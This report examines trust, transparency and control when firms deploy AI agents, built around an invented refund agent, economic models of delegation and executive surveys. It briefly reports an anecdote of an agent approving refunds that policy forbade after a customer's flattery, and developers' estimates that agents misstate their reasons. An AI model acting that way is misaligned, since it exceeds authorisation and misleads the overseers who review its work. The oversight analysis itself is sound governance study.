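# Trust, transparency and control when firms deploy autonomous AI agents

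## What do trust, transparency and control mean when a firm puts an AI agent to work?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Firms use agents to write software, answer customers and handle refunds, and want them to work quickly and without constant help. Firms also want to rely on their agents, see what they do, and stop them when something goes wrong. These wishes are usually called "trust", "transparency" and "control". Each word covers several different things, so a firm can have plenty of one kind of transparency, for example, but lack the kind it needs.

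### Agents, chatbots and scripts

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Software around the model turns some of that text into actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and acts within an environment. An agent's tools are the pieces of software it uses to act, such as a database search, a web browser or a connection to a payment system.

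Suppose a customer writes to a retailer that a kettle stopped working after five weeks. Scripted automation follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, so if the rule is "refund within 30 days", it rejects the request whatever the customer wrote about the fault. A chatbot can discuss the kettle and explain the returns policy, but someone else has to issue the refund. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI in small and medium-sized companies, describes a copilot as assisting a person within a task. Here, it might draft the reply. An agent can read the complaint, look up the order, find that this kettle came with an extended returns period, pay the refund and write to the customer. No one set that sequence in advance. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (2025) distinguishes a workflow, which follows a predefined order, from an agent, in which the language model directs the process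 and the use of tools as it goes.

According to Inside Retail's *Why retailers can't escape responsibility for AI chatbots*, most Australian retailers still use rule-based bots that guide customers through menus. Some large chains have begun to add chatbots built on language models, and agents that rebook deliveries or place orders come next.

Researchers disagree over whether autonomy belongs in the definition of an agent. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, defines an agent as a system that keeps a memory across interactions, plans in several steps, uses tools, and can act without a person's approval at each step. By that definition, a system might stop being an agent if a manager required approval for every step. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, treats autonomy as a result of how someone configures the system and separates it from the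 "action space", the set of actions that the tools make possible. This is closer to the choice a firm faces. Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person must decide or approve something, and the firm sets it separately from the tools. It can let an agent make payments but require a person to sign off on each one, or let an agent run unattended with only tools that can't do much harm.

### The refund agent

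Take a retailer that hands its complaints inbox to an agent. The agent has tools to read customers' messages, look up orders, issue refunds through the payment system and send replies. The retailer also has a written returns policy, a customer service team that used to do this work, and a manager who is responsible for the refund budget.

The retailer is invented, but the product is a real one from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes an agent that looks up an order, processes the refund and updates the customer's record with no human involved. *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025), which AWS published the same day, describes a more cautious arrangement for similar work. The AI pulls the order history, calculates the refund and starts the return while it guides a human representative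 who deals with the customer. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported further additions to the same product line.

An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what its user asked for or authorised. With refunds, the customer asks and the retailer authorises. If a customer asks for £500 but the retailer's policy allows only the price of the kettle, an agent that pays £500 has overreached, even if the request was clear and the payment tool could send that amount.

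### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's or firm's willingness to rely on an agent without checking it. Trustworthiness is how reliably the agent does what people asked and authorised it to do. Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) draw much the same distinction in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, a review of risk management for systems of several agents. They add that trustworthiness is hard to establish because language models generate their output partly at random, so the same complaint can lead to different decisions. A retailer that tests an agent on ten complaints and likes all ten decisions has learned rather little, because an agent that gets one refund decision in twenty wrong will still get ten in a row right about 60% of the time.

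Trust is well placed when it matches trustworthiness, and it can be too high or too low. Automation researchers call relying too much on a system "misuse" and relying too little "disuse."

Amla (2026), a senior vice president at the consultancy Kyndryl, tells a story that illustrates misuse. A customer persuaded a customer service agent to grant a refund and then left a glowing public review, after which the agent began to approve refunds that company policy forbade. Amla names no firm, so the story is more useful as an illustration than as evidence. Still, a retailer that had stopped checking its agent might well notice the change only in its accounts.

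The payments company Klarna is a better documented but less clear-cut case. In February its chief executive said that AI could already do all the jobs that humans do. According to Fortune (2025), he conceded in May that the company had given cost too much weight in organising customer service and that the result was "lower quality", and he said it would invest in human support. Fortune was writing about chatbots, and a wish to save money explains at least as much as misplaced trust does.

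Disuse is harder to spot, because there is no record of the work an agent could have done. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give to agents and then surveyed 115. Some participants would not let an agent run operations on its own in Git, the system that stores the history of a project's code. Yet GitHub's coding agent, for example, works on a separate branch and cannot push changes directly to the main version. It is unclear whether these participants were too strict, because the study recorded their views but did not measure how often the agents would have made mistakes.

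Trustworthiness also varies by task. An agent might handle lost parcels very well but disputes about wear and tear poorly, so whether to trust "the agent" is too broad a question for a retailer to ask.

### Transparency: of what, and to whom

Transparency is how far people can see what an agent did, why it did it and what it had permission to do. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) define it similarly in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* and want the software around an agent to write "activity journals" automatically. These are more commonly called action logs, and they record an agent's inputs, tool calls and results so that the firm can check them later. A firm can also see how the agent did in tests before deployment.

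| What people see | In the refund agent's case | Who has most use for it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The complaint, the order lookup, the amount paid, the reply | The employee on duty; later, an auditor |
| Stated reasons | A note that the kettle was faulty and inside the extended period | The employee who handles a dispute; the customer, in short form |
| Permissions | The tools, the payment limit, the returns policy in the instructions | The manager; an auditor |
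| Test results | The share of old complaints that the agent decided correctly in a trial | The manager who decides whether to deploy it |

The reasons an agent gives for its actions need the most care. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use agents in their work. One estimated that an agent is wrong about why it did something 10% of the time, and sounds confident anyway. The figure is one person's guess, but the problem is general. A firm can confirm in the payment system that £40 left the account, but the agent's note explaining the payment is more text from the same model, so somebody has to compare it with the order.

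People can also believe they understand an agent while doubting what it reports. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, and 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were taking the actions they reported. One interviewee said they understood only the output and "observable things".

A list of permissions shows what an agent can do, but not what the firm meant it to do. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between the two. For example, a £200 payment limit allows an agent to refund £200 for a kettle that the customer dropped down the stairs, but doesn't show that the retailer never intended such refunds.

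People also differ in how much of an agent's work they can see. A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that another team had set up the agent and had probably chosen the model too, so the developer got only "the end-user impact". The retailer could easily have the same problem if the employee who watches every payment doesn't know the limit, while the manager who does never looks at a payment. The customer sees a single decision. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, says firms should at least tell customers that they are dealing with AI if that might affect the customers' decisions.

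### Control before, during and after

Control is the power to limit an agent's actions beforehand, stop them while they happen, or detect and reverse them afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers exercised it in four ways, which the researchers call a priori control, co-planning, real-time monitoring and post hoc review. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the researchers' employer. The researchers acknowledge that the scheme partly reflects their interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run. The scheme is still useful, and most of it applies to refunds.

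**A priori control** means setting limits before giving the agent any task. One developer kept a list of things that the agent must never delete; another used the default settings and had barely looked at the alternatives. The retailer's version is a set of standing rules that allow a kind of action, forbid it, or require the agent to ask first. The rules might allow small refunds, require the agent to ask before making large ones, and forbid refunds to any card other than the one used for the purchase. One interviewee remarked that the agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off "on a tangent", so a limit is more reliable in the payment system, where it holds whatever the model produces, than in the agent's instructions.

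**Co-planning** means drafting a plan with the agent before it starts work. Developers also break the job into small pieces and sometimes write the crucial code themselves. One developer learned the need for this after an agent made an important technical decision and hours later made a different one elsewhere in the same project. An agent hardly needs a plan to handle a single complaint about a kettle. The nearest equivalent would be for staff to work through old complaints with the agent at set-up and settle doubtful cases, such as whether a scratched lid counts as a fault, before any money is paid out.

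**Real-time monitoring** means watching the agent at work and stepping in. The developers rarely did it, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect the reason is that the developers gave agents small, quick tasks. Stepping in was also not very effective. One developer found that once an agent went wrong it did not recover, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. For the refund agent, an employee would watch payments live with a pause button, and would need to press it very quickly.

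A firm can require per-action approval, which slows the agent down because a person must accept each action before the agent takes it. People who face many such requests tend to pay less attention to each one, which is known as approval fatigue. Under automated review, a separate AI model allows or blocks the actions instead of a person.

Two measures apply to any reviewer, human or automated. The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful actions the reviewer stops, and the number of false blocks is how many harmless actions it stops. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 40 are wrong. A reviewer that stops 30 of the 40 has a catch rate of 75%. If it also stops 5% of the 960 correct refunds, it makes 48 false blocks, so 48 of the 78 refunds it stopped were correct.

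Developers talked most about **post hoc review**, which means checking the work once the agent has finished. They found it slow because they were reading code they had not written, and had to read it all again each time the agent made a correction. Many took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan, or treating a passed test as proof that the code was right. For refunds, the CMA tells firms to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers, and to check time limits and amounts in particular.

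Reviewing an agent's work afterwards helps a retailer less than it helps a programmer. A developer can often throw away bad code before anyone uses it, but by the time a reviewer finds a wrong refund, the money has left the account, and the reviewer can do little more than prevent the next one. Wrongly refused refunds are even easier to miss. In the CMA's hypothetical example, a refund agent fails to apply the firm's extended returns policy, and a reviewer who looked only at payments would never see the error.

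Under staged autonomy, a firm lets an agent do more on its own in steps, as the agent's record justifies it. Cheng and colleagues propose four stages, from agents that only advise a human decision-maker to agents that work independently while people set policy. They want evidence of safety before each move, and model the process on the gradual spread of driver assistance in cars. Whether office work will follow the same pattern is an open question.

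### What the retailer has to settle

Before the agent pays its first refund, the retailer needs to decide what the agent may do alone, what the firm will record, and who can stop the agent. What it may do alone will probably differ between a small refund on a lost parcel and a large one on a disputed fault. The log should cover refusals as well as payments, along with the rules in force at the time, or nobody will be able to tell later whether the agent overreached or the policy was bad. A particular person has to be on duty while the agent is working and able to shut off the payment tool. The retailer should not leave that to the supplier, because the CMA holds a firm responsible for what its agent does just as for what an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent.

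## Why would these goals conflict?

A retailer has an AI agent handle its complaints inbox so that staff don't have to read every complaint. The manager then has less information about any one refund than the agent had, but still answers for the refund budget. Economists and management scholars studied this problem with employees, company directors and business partners long before AI agents existed. Much of their thinking also applies to software, though the parts that depend on human feelings and ambitions probably don't.

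### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a board of directors but limited control of what it does.

In their model, a boss hires a subordinate to find a project and carry it out. (Economists call them the "principal" and the "agent", but "agent" would be confusing here.) At the start neither knows which of several projects is good, and at least one is bad enough that nobody should choose blindly. Each can put effort into finding out. If the boss learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns them, she accepts his proposal. She could overrule him, but his project is probably better for her than a guess. So she has formal authority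 in both cases, and he has real authority in the second.

Rubber-stamping of this kind is the best an uninformed boss can do, as long as the subordinate's aims are not too far from her own. The refund manager is in much the same position when the screen shows "kettle, faulty, $38" and a button to approve or refuse. To know whether the refund is right, the manager has to open the complaint, the order and the returns policy, which is the work the retailer bought the agent to do. A manager who presses "approve" a thousand times a day really decides very few of those refunds, even though all of them are formally the manager's decisions.

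Aghion and Tirole write the boss's expected payoff as

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her effort

E is the probability that the boss learns the facts, and e is the probability that the subordinate does. B is what the boss gains from her favourite project. The congruence parameter α is the share of B she can expect if the subordinate gets his favourite instead. Suppose that B is 100, α is 0.8 and e is 0.9. If the boss learns the facts 10% of the time, she can expect 10 + 64.8 = 74.8, before subtracting the cost of her effort. If she learns them 50% of the time, she can expect 50 + 36 = 86, so more supervision looks worthwhile.

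But the subordinate gains most from his research when his own proposal goes through, so he does less of it as the boss intervenes more, and e drops below 0.9. If e falls to 0.4, she can expect only 50 + 16 = 66, less than when she hardly supervised at all. Aghion and Tirole describe this as a trade-off between control and initiative.

Initiative probably matters much less with software. A refund agent doesn't read complaints less carefully because its manager refused yesterday's refunds, unless someone has set it up to learn from refusals in a way that has that effect. But the manager can still be uninformed or overloaded. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss with more subordinates gives less attention to each and approves more projects that she would have rejected if she had known more about them. They find that a firm should still want its bosses to be somewhat overloaded, because a busy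 boss can credibly promise not to interfere, which encourages subordinates to take initiative. If software has no initiative to protect, overloading its supervisor has no such benefit.

When a decision is more urgent, the boss in the model spends less time investigating the proposal, and if she and the subordinate want similar enough things, she approves it without checking. Firms want agents partly for their speed, so they are likely to put their reviewers under the same time pressure.

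Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance which actions are wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes. In those cases, more checking makes people behave better. A refund agent handles some decisions where the wrong action is known in advance and others where it isn't. A refund to a card other than the one the customer paid with is wrong whatever the complaint says, and the payment system can refuse it automatically. Whether a scratched lid counts as a fault is harder to decide, because someone has to know about that particular lid. Control slows the work much more in the second case.

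In the model, control might also reduce transparency. A subordinate who knows something useful may keep it to himself if he and the boss want different things and he expects her to use the information to overrule him. When their aims are close, having a boss can encourage him to speak up. A firm can record an agent's tool calls automatically, so this is likely to be a problem mainly among staff. An employee who approved a bad batch of refunds may be slow to tell a manager who would respond by taking away the employee's authority to approve them.

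### Trust as accepted vulnerability

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control the other party" (quoted in UC San Diego's *Trust*). A manager who reads every complaint before any refund goes out barely trusts the agent in this sense, because few of its mistakes can do harm. A retailer that does rely on the agent has to accept that some wrong refunds will go out.

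Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means competence in a particular domain, which a retailer can test. Integrity means holding to principles that the trusting party accepts. For a refund agent, that might mean applying the returns policy even when a customer argues well. Benevolence, the belief that the other party wants to do good to you, is much harder to apply to software, and it isn't obvious what a retailer would measure.

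They also allow for some people being generally more trusting than others. Two managers could look at the same test results and give the same agent very different amounts of freedom. A firm's trust in an agent can therefore change when it replaces a manager, even if the agent works as before.

Das and Teng (1998), in *Between trust and control*, studied alliances between firms, where each partner has opportunities to take advantage of the other. They argued that a firm's confidence in its partner comes from both trust and control, and that one can add to the other, even though control might seem to replace trust if trust means accepting vulnerability.

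A payment limit shows how both views can be right. If the payment system refuses any refund above $100, the manager needs less trust in the agent, because its worst single mistake costs $100. The same limit might persuade the manager to let the agent pay small refunds on its own. After three months, the retailer would have a record of the agent's behavior that could justify trusting it with larger refunds. Whether firms with more controls do delegate more is an empirical question.

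Control can also make the agent's record misleading. If employees correct the agent's proposals before payments go out, the payments reflect the combined work of the agent and the employees, and the agent may look better than it is. The retailer can avoid this fairly easily by logging each proposal before anyone changes it.

Das and Teng's work on alliances may be a better guide to the retailer's contract with the refund agent's supplier than to the agent itself. The supplier has its own profits to look after, as an alliance partner does, but the agent doesn't.

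### Control and human motivation

Even mild controls can change how people work. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) ran an experimental game in which one player could impose a minimum level of performance before the other chose how much to do. Most second players did less when the first player imposed a minimum. Many of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Control didn't always backfire, though. Its overall effect on the first player's payoff was "nonmonotonic", meaning it did not move steadily in one direction.

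This result concerns human motivation, so it gives no reason to think that a payment limit will make a refund agent work less hard. A long list of prohibitions in the agent's instructions could still change its output, since a language model's output depends on the text it is given, but that would be a different effect and need its own experiments.

The result may well apply to the people who supervise the agent. Suppose the retailer requires each reviewer to check at least 30 refunds an hour and times every decision. Some reviewers may take that as distrust and do little more than meet the quota. This is a guess, because a two-player game is quite different from a customer service department. A retailer could test it by comparing the catch rates of reviewers with and without the quota.

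### When is a check worth its cost?

A firm can estimate whether a check pays for itself. A check is worth making when

catch rate × chance of error × loss > cost of checking

The left side is the loss the firm can expect to avoid by checking one action. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 refunds a day, 2% are wrong, and each wrong one costs the retailer $80. A check takes an employee two minutes and costs the retailer $1. These figures are invented.

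Without checks, the 20 wrong refunds cost $1,600 a day. Checking everything takes about 33 hours of work a day, which is more than four people can do in eight-hour shifts. If the reviewers catch 90% of errors, each check saves an average of 0.9 × 0.02 × $80 = $1.44, which is more than the $1 it costs. If they catch only 30%, each check saves $0.48 and the retailer loses money on it. Checking breaks even when reviewers catch 62.5% of errors.

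Checking also limits speed. If every refund needs approval and one reviewer can approve 30 an hour, an agent that proposes them faster than that only makes the queue longer.

The catch rate has been fixed so far, but it may well depend on how many refunds the retailer asks its reviewers to check. Suppose reviewers who check all 1,000 refunds catch 30% of the 20 errors, or 6. Now suppose the retailer can pick out the riskiest 200 refunds, perhaps because the amounts are large or the complaints are unusual, and these contain 12 of the errors. If the reviewers catch 80% of those 12 because they have less to read, they stop an average of 9.6 errors a day instead of 6, while checking a fifth as many refunds.

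| Daily arrangement | Hours of checking | Errors stopped | Cost of checking | Loss from missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 | $0 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| All 1,000, 90% catch rate | 33 | 18 | $1,000 | $160 | $1,160 |
| All 1,000, 30% catch rate | 33 | 6 | $1,000 | $1,120 | $2,120 |
| Riskiest 200, 80% catch rate | 7 | 9.6 | $200 | $832 | $1,032 |

On these figures, tired reviewers who check everything leave the retailer worse off than having no reviewers. Checking only the riskiest 200 refunds is cheaper than checking all of them, even with attentive reviewers. Only 8 of the other 800 refunds (1%) contain errors, so even a reviewer who caught every error would save just $0.80 per check.

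Most of this gain depends on knowing which refunds are risky. If the retailer picked 200 at random, they would contain about 4 errors. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors would stop 3.2 of them and save $256, only $56 more than the $200 cost of the reviews. A retailer with a new agent may not know where its errors are, so it might have to check a broad range of refunds for a while before it can focus on the risky ones.

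The rule leaves out false blocks. If the 90% reviewers also block 5% of correct refunds, and each false block costs $10 in extra work and lost goodwill, the average cost of a check rises by $0.49 to $1.49, slightly more than the $1.44 it saves.

It also undervalues checks that reveal a repeated mistake. An agent that misreads the extended returns policy might get every kettle complaint wrong, and a reviewer who notices one case can prevent the rest. It may therefore be sensible to check a few low-risk refunds at random. Checking twenty a day would cost $20 and, at an 80% catch rate, directly save about $13, so the retailer would pay roughly $7 a day to discover unexpected problems.

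Applying the rule to each kind of refund makes more sense than applying it to the whole inbox, because averages can hide the refunds that are worth checking. For example, a $5,000 refund with a 1% chance of being wrong is worth checking even if the reviewer catches only 30% of errors, because the check saves $15 on average.

### What executives say about supervision and autonomy

Firms that use agents report the same conflict in broader terms. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), draws on interviews with 11 executives and a spring 2025 survey with 2,102 responses from 116 countries. Of the organisations surveyed, 35% had begun to use agentic AI and another 44% planned to. BCG (2025) reports that 47% said they had no strategy for what they would do with AI.

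Ransbotham and colleagues trace the difficulty to agents being partly like tools and partly like workers. A firm owns an agent as it owns a machine, but has to supervise it as it would an employee, because its output can be unpredictable. In the survey, 76% of respondents saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. The researchers identify four tensions that follow from this:

- **Supervision versus autonomy** is the conflict between overseeing an agent and letting it work alone. In the summary by MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI*, too much supervision can cancel the benefits of autonomy, and too little exposes the firm to risk.
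- **Scalability versus adaptability** is about how far to standardise the work. Tight constraints make an agent predictable but less able to deal with unusual cases.
- **Experience versus expediency** is about when to invest, and whether to build up long-term capability or look for quick returns.
- **Retrofit versus reengineer** is the choice between adding an agent to an existing process and redesigning the process around it.

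The interviews show firms dealing with the first of these in different ways. Margery Connor, the chief data and analytics officer at Chevron, said the company always has a person review the output. Chandra Kapireddy, a former head of generative AI at Truist Bank, doubted that any financial firm let customer-facing AI affect the firm's own decisions without a person involved. But Ransbotham and colleagues report that he used systems both with and without human review at Truist, depending on the risk. Another executive described taking people "out of the loop" for some low-risk uses. These firms seem to be applying something like the review rule, though probably without writing it down.

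Respondents expect agents to have much more freedom. While 10% agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority, 35% expected this to be true in three years. For AI systems that work independently of people, the figures were 14% and 39%. Ransbotham and colleagues misleadingly describe the first change as 250% growth in AI's decision-making authority. The 250% is the expected growth in the share of respondents who agree with the statement, which is very weak evidence of how many decisions AI will make or how important they will be.

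The survey is better evidence of what executives believed in early 2025 than of how agents behave. BCG, which sells advice on adopting AI, sponsored the research and employs three of the five researchers. The tensions may still be real, but these are reasons to be careful with the claim, repeated in an article in Fortune (2025), that leaders can't eliminate them and must learn to manage them. The study didn't test whether a better-designed system would reduce any of them.

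### Which conflicts can better design remove?

If a firm can improve one of its goals without making another worse, the conflict between them came from the design. In the invented figures, a retailer stops more errors, spends less and pays most customers sooner when it switches from having tired reviewers check every refund to having attentive reviewers check only the riskiest 200.

But if the retailer went further and had attentive reviewers check all 1,000, it would stop 8.4 more errors a day, and checking would take almost 27 more hours. Rearranging the same staff can't remove this trade-off, because checking attentively takes time.

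Several other conflicts come from how systems are designed. One arises when people have to check things that software can enforce, such as the rule about which card gets the refund. SAP, the business software company, enforces its rules with software on a larger scale. Its head of AI told Ransbotham and colleagues that a central hub lets the company apply security, privacy and compliance controls to all its business applications.

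Poorly designed approval screens are another cause. If the screen showed the customer's complaint, the order date and the relevant line of the policy together, a check might take 30 seconds and cost $0.25. Even a reviewer with a 30% catch rate would then save more than the check costs, provided the reviewer is faster because the information is easier to find and not because they have stopped reading it.

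Firms can also make some actions easier to reverse. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a subordinate starts a project without approval and the boss can stop it later, at a cost. She does so only when the loss she would avoid is larger than that cost. Getting a mistaken $40 refund back from a customer would probably cost more than $40, so a manager who finds it later will usually let it go. If the retailer tells the customer about the refund at once but holds the payment until the next morning, cancelling it costs much less. The customer waits a little longer for the money, but that is a small drawback for people used to waiting days for a card refund.

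Adding an agent to a process designed for people can also create conflicts. Requiring the manager to approve every refund may have worked when a team of people handled a few dozen a day. If the retailer keeps that rule after an agent starts proposing 1,000 a day, the rule causes most of the overload.

The conflict that remains after these improvements is harder to design away. An agent following a strict returns policy will refuse some customers with good claims, but an agent given room for judgement can judge wrongly. Clearer rules help with foreseen cases, but customers will keep sending complaints that nobody expected.

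An agent's record also goes out of date. Connor said that model updates reach Chevron "every couple of months". After each update, a firm can rely on the previous version's record or take the time to test again. Automated tests make retesting faster, but they only cover the situations that someone included in them.

The retailer also has to choose how much loss to accept. Under the cheapest arrangement in the table, about ten wrong refunds still go out every day, and the retailer could stop more of them by paying for more checking.

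## How much do firms let agents do without asking?

Surveys of managers in 2026 differed widely on how much freedom firms give their AI agents. In one, more than half of the managers said their AI could act without routine review. In another, only 10% of firms let agents make decisions without approval in several parts of the business. Usage records cover a narrower group, mostly programmers, but they don't depend on what a manager knows. Programmers with more experience of an agent are less likely to approve its actions one by one. Teams that build agents for a firm's staff or customers are more cautious, and most of their agents take only a few steps before a person intervenes.

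### What managers report

In August and September 2026, the research firm Vanson Bourne interviewed 3,600 business decision-makers for Avanade, an IT consultancy. All worked for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 59% said the conversational AI and virtual agents their teams use can either act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. The figure was 54% for generative tools that write text or code, and 56% for each of three other kinds of AI, including robotic process automation, which runs scripted tasks.

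These figures combine two levels of freedom. An agent may act within defined rules, such as paying small refunds and passing the rest to staff, or it may complete a whole process, such as settling every complaint. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* gives a partial breakdown for generative AI: 19% of respondents said it completes defined processes from start to finish without routine approval, and 29% said a person must explicitly approve before it acts. If both articles describe the same question, about 35% said their AI acts alone only within defined rules, and they make up most of the "unsupervised" majority.

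Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT company, surveyed 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries. TCS (2026) reports that 10% of enterprises let AI agents execute decisions without human approval "across multiple functions or business areas". The headline of its press release leaves out the quoted condition, and so does Gadgets Magazine's *EXECUTIVES LIKE AI'S PRODUCTIVITY BOOST, BUT FEW TRUST IT TO ACT* (2026). The condition excludes, for example, a retailer whose agent pays every refund without human approval but which uses no agents elsewhere.

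Deloitte, a consultancy and accounting firm, surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries for its 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise*, and 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear limits on what an agent may decide without approval, real-time monitoring, and records of everything an agent did. The figure doesn't show how much autonomy firms grant, because the other 79% could include both firms with hardly any agents and firms that let hundreds run unmonitored.

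A later Deloitte survey of 501 American business leaders, conducted from April to June 2026, is closer to the question. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 16% said their processes were ready for agents that work with little or no human involvement, but 61% believed most of their processes would run that way by 2030.

### Why the answers differ so much

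Much of the spread between surveys comes from their wording. TCS found that 9% of executives had agents capable of "securely orchestrating workflows across enterprise applications". IBM's survey of 1,667 executives found that 48% had agents that act across workflows, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). An executive whose agents work across several systems, but not securely, could say yes to IBM and no to TCS. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports that 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. That is more than four times the TCS figure, but a firm needs only one such agent to count.

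Questions about approval can also produce figures that seem to contradict each other. The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) reports that 77% of respondents to a survey by Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring IT systems, require human approval. A retailer that lets its agent pay refunds below $50 and has a person approve larger ones could truthfully tell Riverbed that it requires approval and tell Avanade that its AI acts without routine review.

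Other surveys measure attitudes to autonomy. Genpact's *92% of Executives Say Agentic AI Will Fundamentally Change Business Operations* (2026) reports that 22% of organisations are comfortable granting agents broad autonomy, but this doesn't show what their agents actually do. In a Harvard Business Review survey described by Fortune (2025), 43% trusted agents with only limited or routine tasks. Reported attitudes can shift quickly. PYMNTS (2026) found that the share of chief product officers who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% in November. PYMNTS attributes this to new trust, but it's hard to believe that so many large firms reconsidered in three months. Some of the change probably came from differences in who answered or how they understood "meaningful".

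Surveys can also use "autonomous" to mean something other than acting without approval. EY (2026) polled 500 leaders in the American technology industry and defined autonomous AI as systems that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Of these leaders, 97% called the pursuit of broad autonomous AI a high or essential priority. That technology is hypothetical, so the figure has almost no bearing on whether a refund agent needs a manager's approval.

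Respondents may also be unsure what an agent is. The software company ChapsVision found in *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026) that only 13% of leaders could easily tell an agent from an assistant or a simple chatbot. Avanade's results seem to have the same problem. Robotic process automation is meant to run without approval, so you would expect its figure to be much higher than the one for tools that draft text, but the figures were 56% and 54%. Some teams may not use process automation at all, but many managers may also have given their general impression of "our AI" five times.

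| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avanade, in Help Net Security | Managers, about their own teams | AI that acts within rules without routine review, or finishes processes unapproved | 54–59% |
| IBM, in EconoTimes | Executives responsible for AI | Agents that act across workflows | 48% |
| Genpact | Executives | Comfort with granting broad autonomy | 22% |
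| Deloitte, in News Anyway | American business leaders | Processes ready for agents with little or no human involvement | 16% |
| TCS | Senior leaders, about the enterprise | Unapproved decisions in several functions | 10% |

The results also depend on who was asked. Avanade's managers described their own teams, while TCS's senior leaders described whole enterprises. If one team in ten at every large company let an agent run freely, the result would be 10% if managers were asked about their own teams, 100% if leaders were asked whether any team in their company did this, and possibly 0% if leaders were asked whether the practice was common across the company.

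When ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure IT systems, asked how humans oversee AI decisions at their organisations, 20% of respondents did not know. Another 36% said people approve most AI actions beforehand, 26% said people review selected decisions afterwards, and 11% said people step in only when alerted. People who don't know are more likely to guess when a survey has no "don't know" option.

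Low figures can also reflect a lack of agents more than caution about them, because a firm still trying out its first agent hasn't really decided how much to trust agents in general. HFS Research (2026) surveyed 505 executives at very large companies and found that 7% operate with high autonomy in critical workflows. But in an HFS sample of the same size, which Infosys published, 80% of organisations were still in the first two of four stages of adoption. In Deloitte's later survey, 42% of firms were testing small numbers of agents or had only a few in use.

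Most of the sponsors sell help with AI. Avanade (2024) calls Microsoft and Accenture its parents and offers to manage and monitor clients' AI. Its survey found widespread autonomy, and 87% of respondents wanted better ways to approve, monitor and control AI. TCS announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic in June, according to India Education Diary's *TCS and Anthropic launch Global Premier Partnership to drive Enterprise AI scaling* (2026). Its survey found little autonomy, and its head of AI services said that concerns about security and governance hold firms back "and rightly so", and that the right controls would be the next big focus. Opposite findings can therefore support the same sales pitch, that firms need controls either to make their many unsupervised agents safe or to move beyond having only a few. This may help explain which numbers reached the headlines, though it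 doesn't mean that either company distorted its numbers.

Together, the surveys make it fairly likely that AI acting within set limits is common in large firms and that agents with broad freedom across a business are rare. They don't support a more exact estimate.

### What happens when people gain experience with an agent

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026. The paper uses data from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs computer code. It also uses a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) made through Anthropic's API, which other firms' software uses to reach Claude.

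At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic describes this as a steady build-up of trust, but adds that people may just be setting up the product the way they always wanted it.

Another possible reason is that people who use an agent heavily differ from casual users in their jobs, skills or patience with approval prompts. Some of them might have approved everything automatically from early on. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to separate the effect of experience from these differences.

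Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.) Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting.

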